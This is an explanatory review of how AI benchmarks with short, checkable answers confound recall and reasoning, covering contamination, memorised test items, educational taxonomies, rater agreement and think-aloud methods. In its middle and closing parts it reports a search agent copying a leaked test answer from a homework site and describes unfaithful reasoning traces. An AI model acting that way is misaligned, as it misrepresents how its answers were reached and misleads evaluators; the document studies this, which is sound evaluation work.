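# Separating recall from reasoning in AI tests with short, checkable answers

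## What do recall and reasoning mean when an AI model answers a test question?

The companies and researchers who build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks given to different models and scored the same way each time. Most benchmarks rely at least partly on closed-answer questions, which each have one correct answer set in advance. The model either picks an option from a list or writes a short number, word or expression, and a program checks the response against the answer key. A question that takes a short written answer and offers no options is called an exact-match question. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 81.3% scored at least some responses by exact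 matching, and 40.7% used no other method. Only 13.0% had people rate any responses.

Closed answers are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Human experts are slow and expensive graders. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) argues that open-ended questions probe reasoning better, but it also notes that human graders bring bias, react to the order in which they read the responses, and give marks that another group may fail to reproduce. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the difficulty of grading in terms of sets. An ordinary question has many correct responses, since people can phrase one point in countless ways, and a grader has to decide whether a given response is one of them. A closed question has only one correct response, so a simple comparison is enough. This also makes closed answers useful in reinforcement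 learning, where a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. A rule can give a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 for anything else, which avoids the need to train a second model to judge quality, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025).

Grading still takes some judgement. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, about three-quarters of them exact-match. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) use a language model to compare each response with the key, so that a decimal can match a fraction. This leaves little room for opinion, though. Chandak and colleagues found that on hard competition mathematics, even a very small model given the reference answer agreed almost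 perfectly with rule-based grading (0.97 on a scale where 1 is full agreement).

Checking an answer does not show how the model reached it, which it can do in at least two ways. Recall means producing an answer, or a fact needed for it, from what training stored in the model or, for a human examinee, from earlier learning. Reasoning means deriving an answer that is not stored, by combining facts or rules in steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates recall with a question from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. The question is which fallacy consists in arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and the answer is "appeal to ignorance". A reader who has never met the term cannot work it out from the question alone, though the four options give some help. The paper describes reasoning as a search through intermediate ideas, with a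 length that depends on the problem, and recommends that examiners grade the search as well as its result. Between recall and reasoning it places "comprehension", where a strong association is enough. For example, a model can choose "populated areas" over "the desert" as the place to go to find people without taking any steps. Because nothing is derived, comprehension belongs with recall in a two-way division, though the fit is imperfect.

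### One example in three versions

Carbon-14 is a radioactive form of carbon, and its half-life is the time in which half of any sample decays. An examiner could write three questions about it:

(a) What is the half-life of carbon-14?

(b) The half-life of carbon-14 is 5,730 years. How much of an 80 g sample remains after 17,190 years?

(c) How much of an 80 g sample of carbon-14 remains after 17,190 years?

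Question (a) requires a fact, the half-life of 5,730 years, which comes from measurement and cannot be derived from the question's wording. Question (b) supplies the half-life and requires a derivation. Dividing 17,190 by 5,730 gives three half-lives, so the sample halves three times, from 80 g to 40 g, then 20 g, then 10 g. (In general, a mass m₀ shrinks to m₀ × (1/2)^(t/T) after time t, where T is the half-life.) Question (c) requires both the fact and the derivation. All three questions have a short number as their answer and could be graded by the same line of code, so the answer format alone does not determine whether a question requires recall, reasoning or both.

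The versions don't completely separate recall from reasoning. Even (b) requires some recall, since the examinee has to know what a half-life is. A wrong answer to (c) can come from either a memory error or a calculation error. A model that recalls the half-life as 5,700 years and calculates correctly gets about 9.89 g, which is marked wrong under a strict check against 10. A model that recalls the right figure but makes a mistake in the division is also marked wrong. For cases like this, Bean and colleagues recommend testing the background knowledge separately and adjusting the scores. With carbon-14, that would mean asking (a) alongside (c).

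There is some evidence that models produce recalled and reasoned answers differently. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of five million training documents influenced two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it existed elsewhere in the sample. The documents that influenced those answers tended to demonstrate a procedure, such as a formula or code for finding a slope, and a document that influenced one answer usually influenced answers to other questions of the same type. By analogy, a model would draw on pages that state the figure 5,730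 to answer (a), and on worked decay problems with other numbers to answer (b). However, the mathematics was easy (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), and it is unclear whether harder questions would show as clear a difference.

### Stored facts, memorised questions and lookups

People who write about benchmarks use "recall" loosely to mean remembering a fact, having memorised the test question, or sometimes looking something up with a search tool. These affect a score quite differently.

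A model that answers (a) correctly without tools has stored a fact. There is nothing wrong with that, and some tests set out to measure it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite in which one part, FACTS Parametric, asks models to answer 2,104 questions from memory, each about a single fact that appears in Wikipedia. Another part, FACTS Search, gives the model a search tool. GPT-5 mini scored 16.0% from memory, against 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With search, GPT-5 mini was slightly ahead, at 67.9% to 63.9%. The two parts are separate benchmarks, so the gap between a model's two scores is not purely the benefit of searching. Still, such a large shift in the models' relative scores suggests that knowing a fact and finding one are different skills.

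If a model has a search tool, (c) tests only whether it can find the half-life and use it, not whether it already knows it. On HLE, xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 rose from 25.4% without web access to 38.6% with it, according to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Some of a gain like that may come from legitimate research, and some from finding the test question and its answer on a website. Wang and colleagues followed one search agent, Tongyi Deep Research, through six sets of medical questions. In MedMCQA, the most exposed set, the agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from the web, and it scored 97.5% where it did so. In one logged case, it found the answer on the homework site Chegg and dropped its line of reasoning. On biology and chemistry questions from HLE, they estimated that leaked answers inflated scores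 by up to 4%. That figure is for another agent and a small subset of questions, but it suggests that leaked answers explain only a minor part of Grok 4's 13-point gain.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question this way does not need to search for the answer. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact copies from "syntactic" contamination, where the training data contain a reworded version. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The models were given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same test and their correct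 answers, none of which appeared in the input. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions. One coding problem came out with the original's misspelling, "examble". The method counted only complete matches, ignoring capitals and spacing, so it misses reworded leaks, and a low count does not prove that a model is free of contamination.

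Exposure to a question also doesn't guarantee that a model will answer it from memory. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested the effect of exposure on 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four candidate values. The correct value depended on an arbitrary private association that nobody could work out from the task, so a model without exposure could only guess, at 25% accuracy. Singh trained two variants of each model, each on the associations for a different half of the tasks, and compared them on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks. Since the answers couldn't be derived, the whole gain must be recall, and it is modest given that the training data repeated each record 32 times. Finding a test question in the training data is therefore not enough to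 determine how much it raised the score.

### What a question demands and what a model did

The cognitive demand of a question is the kind of thinking it requires of a specified group of examinees. The response process is what a particular examinee does between reading the question and answering it. Question (b) requires a short derivation from a chemistry student who has not seen it before. A model that has seen (b) word for word in training can write "10 g" without doing the division. The question still requires a derivation from the student, but that does not describe the model's response process.

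Wu and colleagues tested for this possibility by withholding part of the question. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, concerns how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was given only the first 40% of the text, which breaks off before any mention of 2^24. It completed the question verbatim, which it could not have done by reasoning, and gave the correct answer, 7. When the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in the set, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

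These results show that the model could have answered many MATH-500 problems from memory, but not that it did so when given the full text, because a model may be able both to recite a problem and to solve it. Qwen2.5 models correctly answered some of the new arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated, where memory of the answers was no help, though accuracy fell as the number of steps grew. Singh argues more generally that even a verbatim response does not reveal whether a correct answer came from ability or from prior access.

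Some cases fall between recall and reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three GSM8K-style problems with one that has seen ten thousand. The next problem may take real search for the first model but be closer to muscle memory for the second. Similarly, a model that has seen thousands of half-life problems with other numbers still has to work out 10 from 80, 5,730 and 17,190. This probably counts as reasoning, but it is well-rehearsed and may not carry over to a decay problem with an unfamiliar set-up.

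We also can't assume that memory explains most of what current models do. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs reasoning questions about real facts with questions that have the same structure but use invented facts. It concludes that direct recall of facts is not the main effect of memory in recent models. This result is about stored facts, and doesn't show how much memorised test questions contribute.

### What hangs on the difference

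Most people who read a benchmark score want to know how the model will do on new questions. A model that derived its answers should do about as well on new questions of the same kind, but one that recited them might do much worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes scores recomputed with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 91.2% to 17.2% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models. The 17.2% is probably too low, since the model may be able to solve some of the problems it can recite, but the original 91.2% doesn't show how many of those it can solve.

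Conclusions about training methods can go wrong in the same way. Several research groups had reported that Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when they were trained with random rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on their newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They attribute the earlier gains to the models' memory of the test problems.

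Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the ability it is named after. A test full of questions like (a) can have good construct validity as a test of knowledge. Validity is weaker when a benchmark is presented as a test of reasoning but a model can answer many of its questions from memory. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, despite likely contamination, but ask for more clarity where people use its scores to make claims about logical reasoning. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their co-authors also limit what they claim for HLE, whose rules aim to exclude questions that a model could answer from memory or by simple search. They write that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest that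 a model can do research on its own.

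## How do educational tests classify questions by the thinking they require?

School and university examiners were trying to tell recall from reasoning decades before AI benchmarks existed. They mostly do it by having a rater read each question, consider what a student would have to do to answer it, and pick a level from a fixed list. The level describes the thinking the question requires, not how any particular student answered it.

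### Bloom's taxonomy and its revision

The best-known classification began as a way for American universities to share exam questions. Krathwohl recalls in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) that Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, wanted banks of questions that measured the same thing and enlisted measurement specialists from across the country to help. In *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives* (1956), Bloom, Engelhart and colleagues defined six levels, from simple to complex. The examples below are shortened from their handbook, and the last column gives each level's name in a 2001 revision.

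| Level in 1956 | What the student does | Example | Name in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Remembers something in nearly the form it was taught | Which government department could tell you where the main US oil fields are? | Remember |
| Comprehension | Grasps the meaning of a text, table or diagram | According to this table, did states spend over five times as much on highways as on health in 1930? | Understand |
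| Application | Uses a known principle in a new situation | If the Earth moved closer to the Sun, what would happen to the length of the year? | Apply |
| Analysis | Breaks material into parts and relates them | Poorer families got less medical attention. What must you assume to conclude that they were healthier? | Analyse |
| Synthesis | Puts elements together into something new | Set this poem to music. | Create (now the top level) |
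| Evaluation | Judges something against criteria | Which of these pupils' reasons for a belief are the best ones? | Evaluate |

Questions with closed answers appear well above the bottom level. The handbook's version of the Earth question is multiple choice, and so is one of its Evaluation examples, in which test-takers choose which of five measures would do least to curb political pressure groups. Of the examples in the table, only the musical composition clearly needs a human judge.

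The 1956 Knowledge level combined what a student knows with the act of remembering it. *A Taxonomy for Learning, Teaching, and Assessing* (Anderson and Krathwohl, 2001) separated the two. Raters now choose a kind of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural, or metacognitive, meaning knowledge about thinking) and, separately, one of the six processes. Recall therefore covers methods as well as facts. A question that asks for the half-life of carbon-14 requires remembering factual knowledge. A question that asks for the decay formula requires remembering procedural knowledge, and one that asks the student to use the formula on new numbers requires applying that knowledge.

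The revision doesn't specify where reasoning starts. Remember is clearly recall, but Understand, the second-lowest level, includes "inferring", and one of Anderson and Krathwohl's examples is to infer a foreign language's grammatical principles from examples, which is a derivation. When discussing language models in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) draw their main line between Understand and Apply. They illustrate Apply with a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unfamiliar language, which is very close to Anderson and Krathwohl's example of Understand. Two researchers could therefore use the same taxonomy and report quite different shares of reasoning questions in the same test.

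### Depth of Knowledge and TIMSS

Norman Webb, an American education researcher, introduced Depth of Knowledge (DOK) in 1997 to check whether tests match the standards they are supposed to cover. If a state's standards ask pupils to plan an investigation, a test full of definitions is a poor match even if every definition comes from the right topic. DOK has four levels, and carbon-14 can supply an example of each:

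- **Level 1, recall:** What is the half-life of carbon-14?
- **Level 2, skills and concepts:** Use this table of measurements to estimate the half-life.
- **Level 3, strategic thinking:** Two laboratories have dated the same bone differently. Decide which date is better supported, and explain why.
- **Level 4, extended thinking:** Over several weeks, plan and carry out a study that dates a site by more than one method.

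The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which compares fourth- and eighth-grade pupils across countries, uses three "cognitive domains". Knowing covers facts, concepts and routine procedures, so in mathematics it would include working out 80 ÷ 8. Applying means using that knowledge on fairly familiar problems, such as scaling up a recipe from four people to ten. Reasoning covers unfamiliar or more complex problems. For example, five numbers have a mean of 8, and adding a sixth leaves the mean unchanged. What is the sixth number? (It is 8, and a pupil who sees why doesn't need to know the other five.)

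The bottom category in both schemes includes more than recall. TIMSS counts routine calculation as knowing, and Webb's level 1 for mathematics includes one-step procedures and simple uses of a formula. A rater could reasonably put carbon-14 question (b), which supplies the half-life and asks for three halvings, at Webb's level 1 or 2. Under the revised Bloom taxonomy it would be Apply. The share of level 1 questions in a test therefore doesn't show what share a student could answer from memory.

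### Why depth is meant to be independent of difficulty

A question's difficulty is usually the share of some group that gets it wrong. Obscure content, confusing wording or a topic that the teacher skipped can all raise it. Depth is supposed to describe only the thinking that the question requires, and Structural Learning's *Webb's DOK Levels*, a guide for teachers, warns against confusing depth with difficulty. The distinction follows from Webb's purpose, because a test writer can make a recall question as hard as they like by choosing a more obscure fact, but it will never match a standard that calls for planning or argument.

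Some questions in AI benchmarks require only recall but are hard for almost anybody. For example, one of the 6,000 factual questions in AA-Omniscience asks in what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". This is a level 1 question because a model can't work out the year by reasoning and must have it stored. In *Beyond Confidence*, a study of how well language models judge their own chances of success, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) ran six models on questions from AA-Omniscience, and accuracy ranged from 14% to 57%. All six did better on a set of questions about causes and effects in short passages, scoring between 56% and 75%. Guessing among four options would earn 25% on that second set, but all six still did better on it after correcting for guessing. Some of the causal questions may need little more than careful reading,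 though they still require more than retrieving a stored fact.

Easy questions can also require reasoning. If every bottle in a crate is green and this bottle came from the crate, what colour is it? Nearly everyone would get this right by working it out, since few people would have memorised the answer.

Some benchmarks record a question's Bloom level separately from its difficulty. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,400 questions to compare routers, programs that send each user's query to one of several language models. It labels every question with a Bloom level based on the question's content. It rates difficulty by how many of 42 models answered correctly, so a question is hard if no more than four did and easy if at least 20 did. Difficulty measured this way will fall as models improve, even though a question's Bloom level can stay the same.

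### How raters are trained and how their agreement is measured

The labels are only useful if different raters would give the same ones. Raters usually train by studying the definitions and then discussing sample questions. For the Nebraska Department of Education's *2010 Nebraska Mathematics Alignment Report* (2010), a trainer took reviewers through Webb's four levels and examples of questions at each. The reviewers then individually rated the state's "indicators", its detailed statements of what pupils should be able to do, and discussed their ratings as a group until they reached a consensus. This discussion probably improves the final ratings, but the consensus alone doesn't show how much the reviewers disagreed at first.

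Bloom and colleagues recommended a more demanding method, in which raters solve each question themselves and notice the mental processes they use. They also warned that picking out the right option in a multiple-choice question may involve different processes from considering the wrong ones.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of questions that two raters put at exactly the same level. Researchers often add the percentage that fall within one level of each other. Both figures include agreement by luck. Two people who labelled at random, spreading their labels evenly over Bloom's six levels, would agree exactly on 17% of questions and come within one level on 44%. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

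κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters.

Even trained professionals can disagree about a question's DOK level. *How Item Writers Understand Depth of Knowledge* examined people who write questions for a Midwestern state's alternate assessments, which are tests for pupils with significant cognitive disabilities. Many understood the key features of DOK, but some struggled to define it or had misconceptions about it. Their ratings were not fully consistent with those of separate committees of educators, with notable differences between subjects. If a writer intends a question to be level 3 and a committee rates it level 2, it is hard to know which is right because there is no independent measurement to compare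 them with.

### Do the levels form a hierarchy?

Bloom and colleagues intended the levels of their 1956 taxonomy to build on each other. If a simple behaviour is A, the next level combines it with something else to make AB, and the one after that is ABC. They therefore predicted that students would get questions requiring only A right more often than questions requiring AB. This was generally true in their own examinations. Students did better on specific facts than on abstractions, and better on knowing a principle than on using it in a new situation. When they plotted students' scores on simple questions against their scores on complex ones, more students did well on the simple questions and badly on the complex ones than the reverse.

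They described this evidence as "not entirely satisfactory", and caution is warranted because any two tests of unequal difficulty tend to produce the same pattern. If students took one test on famous dates and another on obscure dates, more would do well only on the famous dates than only on the obscure ones, even though both tests require nothing but recall. To show that one level depends on another, researchers would need to match the tests for difficulty and then look for students who can do the complex task without the simple one.

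Bloom and colleagues also reported that the relationship between levels depends on teaching. Students' scores on different kinds of objective were very highly correlated under one curriculum, but the correlations were close to chance under another. A fixed hierarchy of mental abilities would not obviously produce such a large difference, so some of the apparent structure seems to come from what schools teach together.

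The 2001 revision of Bloom's taxonomy made a weaker claim about the order of its levels. Krathwohl explains that the revised levels may overlap, and that explaining something (part of Understand) can be more complex than executing a routine procedure (part of Apply). He still expects the centres of the six categories to run from simple to complex, and thinks the evidence would support this about as well as it supported the original order. This is enough to justify a rough ranking but not to treat the levels as numbers, so an "average Bloom level" for a benchmark would mean very little.

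### Whose thinking does the label describe?

The main objection to all these schemes is that the thinking a question requires depends on what the examinee has already been taught. Bloom and colleagues raised this objection themselves, with the example of two students who solve the same algebra problem. One remembers the solution from having had the identical problem in class, while the other has never seen it and has to reason it out from general principles.

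Two questions in the handbook show how much a classification depends on what the student has already seen. Both ask students to choose principles that explain a physical fact. One asks why sunburn is worst around midday, and the handbook classes it as Application on the assumption that the problem is new to the student. The other asks why a string that can pull a brick steadily will break if jerked. The handbook classes it as Knowledge, without saying what it assumes the student has seen. A teacher who had never covered the brick example might well call it Application too.

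They answered that raters must know or assume the examinees' background before classifying a question. Users of DOK do this by tying each level to a stated population. Central Rivers AEA, an education agency in Iowa, tells teachers to consider what pupils in the relevant grade would normally know already, and not to rely on the question's verb ("describe", "explain") alone. The label then applies to typical pupils in that grade, so it can be correct even if one pupil has seen the problem at home.

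This works fairly well in schools because pupils in the same grade have followed a similar curriculum and teachers know roughly what it covered. A language model's closest equivalent to a curriculum is its training data, which few outsiders can inspect and which may contain the test. It is unclear which population should replace the eighth-graders.

Raters could base the label on a group of people, such as second-year chemistry students who have not seen the question. It is reasonably clear what these students are likely to know, and the label would not change with each new model. However, the label could be a poor guide to what a model has to do. Bonial and colleagues point out that people tend to apply a rule of thumb, whereas a model may have memorised enormous amounts of text. Remembering on that scale can look like understanding or even applying to a human observer.

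Bhattacharyya and colleagues instead chose an idealised model that already has all the relevant knowledge. In their instructions, they ask what this model would still need to do. Carbon-14 question (c) leaves out the half-life, but the model would know that it is 5,730 years and would only have to do the calculation. The difficulty is deciding what counts as relevant knowledge, because if it includes a worked solution to the same question, every question becomes a test of recall.

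A third possibility is to use real models whose training data are public, and to search those data for the question, its answer and the facts it needs. This is closer to what Bloom and colleagues had in mind, but each model would need its own set of labels. The labels would also be somewhat uncertain, since Singh's experiment showed that exposure doesn't guarantee recall. It would take less work to define the population as models trained before the question was written. That rules out exact copies in the training data, but not older questions that differ only in their numbers.

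A stated group of people is probably the most practical choice, as long as benchmark authors also report what they know about each model's exposure to the questions.

### Language models as labellers

Labelling thousands of questions by hand is slow, so some AI researchers have language models do it. Lu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to assign each question a level from the revised Bloom taxonomy. If several levels might apply, they told the model to choose the highest one required. This follows the 1956 handbook, which places an objective in the most complex class that fits. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the same six levels but told their labellers to assign the lowest level that fully accounts for what the question requires, and not to go higher just because the subject seems complex.

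Carbon-14 question (c) is classified as Apply under both rules. The examinee has to remember the half-life, understand what a half-life is, and apply a halving procedure. Apply is the highest of these levels and also the lowest that fully accounts for the question, because remembering and understanding alone don't complete the calculation. The two rules will agree whenever the labeller is clear about which steps are necessary and treats the levels as cumulative.

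The highest-level and lowest-level rules can give different labels when it is unclear which steps are necessary. One question in RouterArena asks for the effect of an outbreak of political violence in a nation. The options are that many citizens moved to the capitol or that many took refuge in other territories. DeepSeek-V3.1 labelled this Analyse. Most readers would pick the second option at once because they strongly associate violence with refuge, and Nwadike and colleagues call that kind of association comprehension. Under the lowest-level rule, Understand seems enough. In cases like this, the highest-level rule will tend to make a benchmark look more demanding than it is. The lowest-level rule could make it look less demanding, since a labeller might overlook a step that most examinees need.

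Both rules also label (b) and (c) as Apply, although a model that calculates perfectly but doesn't know the half-life would get (b) right and could get (c) wrong. Bhattacharyya and colleagues partly address this with a second classification, based on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). When a task involves both retrieval and reasoning, the labeller chooses System 1 if missing knowledge is the more likely cause of failure, and System 2 if errors in reasoning are. By that rule, (c) would be System 1 for a model that is good at arithmetic but has patchy knowledge of chemistry, and System 2 for one that knows chemistry but is weak at arithmetic. It would be simpler to list the required fact and the required calculation separately, as the Q-matrix in a cognitive diagnostic model does.

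Lu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between the model's labels and people's. They asked 18 student volunteers to label 450 questions, sampled across subjects and Bloom levels, under the same instructions as the model. The students and the model agreed exactly on 54.9% of the questions and were within one level on 76.7%. If the labels had been spread evenly over the six levels, the exact agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.46. Some of the disagreement may come from the taxonomy rather than the model, and having several students label the same questions would help to show how much.

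Lu and colleagues consider this good enough for their purpose of ensuring that the dataset covered a range of cognitive skills. It would be less adequate for estimating how much of a benchmark is recall. Errors that confuse Remember with a higher level matter most for that estimate, and an overall agreement rate doesn't measure how common they are. DeepSeek-V3.1 also received the name of each question's source dataset and the correct answer. Either could have influenced its label, for instance if it associates a particular dataset with reasoning.

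Bhattacharyya and colleagues had three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) label 38 tasks under five classification schemes, including Bloom's, and took the majority verdict. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.57, which they describe as moderate, and all three models disagreed in 3% of cases. The models labelled each task as a whole, from a description and one example question. This is coarse, since a single chemistry task could contain both (a), which needs only the half-life, and (c). The kappa also measures only agreement among the models, and models trained on similar text could misread a task in the same way.

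## How can one check what kind of thinking produced an answer?

A Bloom level or a DOK rating is a prediction about what examinees will do with a question, so checking it requires evidence about the examinees. Researchers who study school tests ask people to talk while they work, time them, or test whether a theory of the steps needed to answer predicts which questions people get wrong. Some of these methods can also be used on language models. With models, unlike pupils, researchers can also switch off parts of the system and see which answers get worse.

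### Listening to people while they answer

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the standard American reference on testing, published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Its 2014 edition lists response processes as one of five sources of evidence for validity. This evidence concerns how well what examinees do as they answer matches the ability the score is supposed to reflect.

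Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace this category to the 1999 edition. Under that edition, anyone whose interpretation of a score relies on an assumption about how examinees think should support that assumption with theory or data. Calling a test a reasoning test makes such an assumption. According to *Evidence based on Response Processes*, a note from NAGB, the board that sets policy for the main US national school tests, people who claim that a test measures higher-order thinking need to show that examinees are not just recalling something.

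Few test makers check what kind of thinking produced an answer. Padilla and Benítez cite one review of validity research in which only 1.8% of papers looked at response processes, and another that found 14% in research on medical outcomes. Timing is one of the easier kinds of evidence to collect. The makers of a Massachusetts test for adult learners used response times to rule out guessing without reading the questions. Ercikan and Por describe how digital tests can now capture data on response processes at a large scale. But timing is better at detecting guesses than at separating recall from reasoning, because a well-practised calculation can be as quick as a remembered fact.

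The more direct method is the think-aloud interview. Jacqueline Leighton describes how to run one in a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017). One of her examples is a multiple-choice question about how much cocoa a cupcake recipe needs for 60 people if it needs 2½ cups for 4 (the answer is 37.5 cups). Before the interviews, the researcher writes down the steps a pupil of moderate ability should take, from identifying the problem to verifying the answer. The pupil then talks while solving it. If the pupil is silent for more than ten seconds, the interviewer says "keep talking". This is essentially the only prompt allowed, because a question like "why did you do that?" can lead the pupil to invent a theory. At least two raters then compare the transcript with the expected steps.

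The timing matters because people are poor at reconstructing their thinking afterwards. A pupil who later says "I set up an equation and solved for the unknown" is giving a summary that may not match what happened. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people generally can't report their mental processes accurately and offer plausible stories instead. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who developed the think-aloud method, replied that accuracy depends on the procedure. They pointed to a card-sorting experiment in which participants had seemed unable to describe the rule they were following. When other researchers clarified the instructions, participants described their rule correctly in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The rule was simple, though, so this doesn't show that a pupil can describe a long piece of algebra equally well.

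Leighton also says that think-alouds need questions of moderate difficulty, because these make people work in a controlled way that they can put into words. This makes recall hard to detect. A pupil who knows the half-life of carbon-14 will say "5,730 years" and have nothing to add, but a pupil who does an easy calculation automatically may also give only the answer. Think-alouds are therefore better at confirming reasoning than at ruling it out. They are also slow to collect and code, so samples tend to be small.

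### How well do test writers predict students' thinking?

Gierl (1997), in *Comparing Cognitive Representations of Test Developers and Students on a Mathematics Test*, used think-alouds to check Bloom's taxonomy. Thirty Grade 7 students talked through problems from a large-scale mathematics test, and Gierl used a coding system based on the taxonomy to classify what they did. The students used the processes the question writers had expected in 53.7% of cases. The match rate differed between high and low achievers, and between the two areas of mathematics on the test. Gierl concluded that the taxonomy is not an accurate guide to the processes students will use.

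Some of the mismatch probably comes from the coding, since Lu and colleagues found that even labellers who only read the questions often disagree. A match of 53.7% could therefore combine fairly good predictions with noisy labels. Still, the difference between high and low achievers is what one would expect if the same question is routine for some students and new to others. Given these numbers, a benchmark's published Bloom levels would be weak evidence of how a particular examinee answered.

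### Predicting difficulty from the steps

The American psychologist Susan Embretson developed an approach that doesn't rely on what people say. A researcher starts with a theory of the steps a question requires, codes every question for those steps, and checks whether the codes predict which questions people find hard. In a common version, the linear logistic test model, the chance of a correct answer is

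P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), with b = c + q₁η₁ + q₂η₂ + …

Here θ is the examinee's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Each q is the number of times the question requires a certain step, each η is the difficulty that one such step adds, and c is a constant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that recalling a half-life adds 1.0 to a question's difficulty and each halving adds 0.4. Carbon-14 question (b) supplies the half-life and needs three halvings, so its difficulty is c + 1.2. Question (c) also requires recalling the half-life, so its difficulty is c + 2.2. An examinee with a 50% chance of answering (b) correctly would have about a 27% chance on (c). If results across a whole set of questions match the predictions, that supports the theory of which steps the questions require. If people had memorised the answers, the number of halvings should make little difference.

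CRESST, an assessment research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied this model to mathematics tests for grades 4, 8 and 11, as part of a programme that also included think-aloud sessions. Combining the methods makes sense because the statistics describe a group, not one pupil's response. Question features also tend to occur together. For example, questions with more steps are often longer, so the model may attribute difficulty to the steps when it comes from the reading.

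The same logic works for language models. Qwen2.5 is less accurate on Wu and colleagues' longer arithmetic problems, which fits calculation better than lookup. But researchers would need to estimate the weights again for models, since steps that are hard for children may be easy for a model. Findings from human think-alouds don't carry over to models either. Padilla and Benítez describe a questionnaire on family support that people who lived alone and people who lived with others answered through different psychological processes. If two groups of people can differ in this way, evidence from pupils can hardly establish how a model answers.

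### Is a reasoning trace a think-aloud?

Many current models write a reasoning trace before their final answer. Like a think-aloud transcript, the trace gives the steps in order and often includes false starts and checks. It is better evidence in one respect, because a model may need the text it writes to reach its answer, while a pupil can usually solve the cupcake problem in silence.

Nwadike and colleagues explain why with a formal version of their idea that reasoning is search. A model starts from a problem x and moves through a series of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, choosing each operation f based on the previous state. It stops at the first state that passes a test, H(x, s) = 1. In question (b), each state could be the mass left and the time elapsed. The states would then be 40 g after 5,730 years, 20 g after 11,460, and 10 g after 17,190, where the search stops because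 the full time has elapsed.

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many steps in a row the model can carry out in one pass. It can carry out as many as the problem requires by writing down each result and reading it back. Three halvings could easily fit into a single pass, however, so a model that answers "10 g" without writing out any steps has not necessarily recalled the answer.

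A trace can help produce the answer, but it doesn't always. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. A model that has memorised "10 g" and writes out three halvings without using them has produced a valid but unfaithful trace. If another model miscounts, writes out four halvings and uses them to reach 5 g, its trace is faithful but invalid.

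One suggested test of faithfulness is to change a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes accordingly. In the carbon-14 example, an experimenter could change the second result from 20 g to 30 g and let the model continue. A model that depends on its trace should answer 15 g. An answer of 10 g would suggest that the model did not depend on its trace, although it might also have noticed the error and corrected it.

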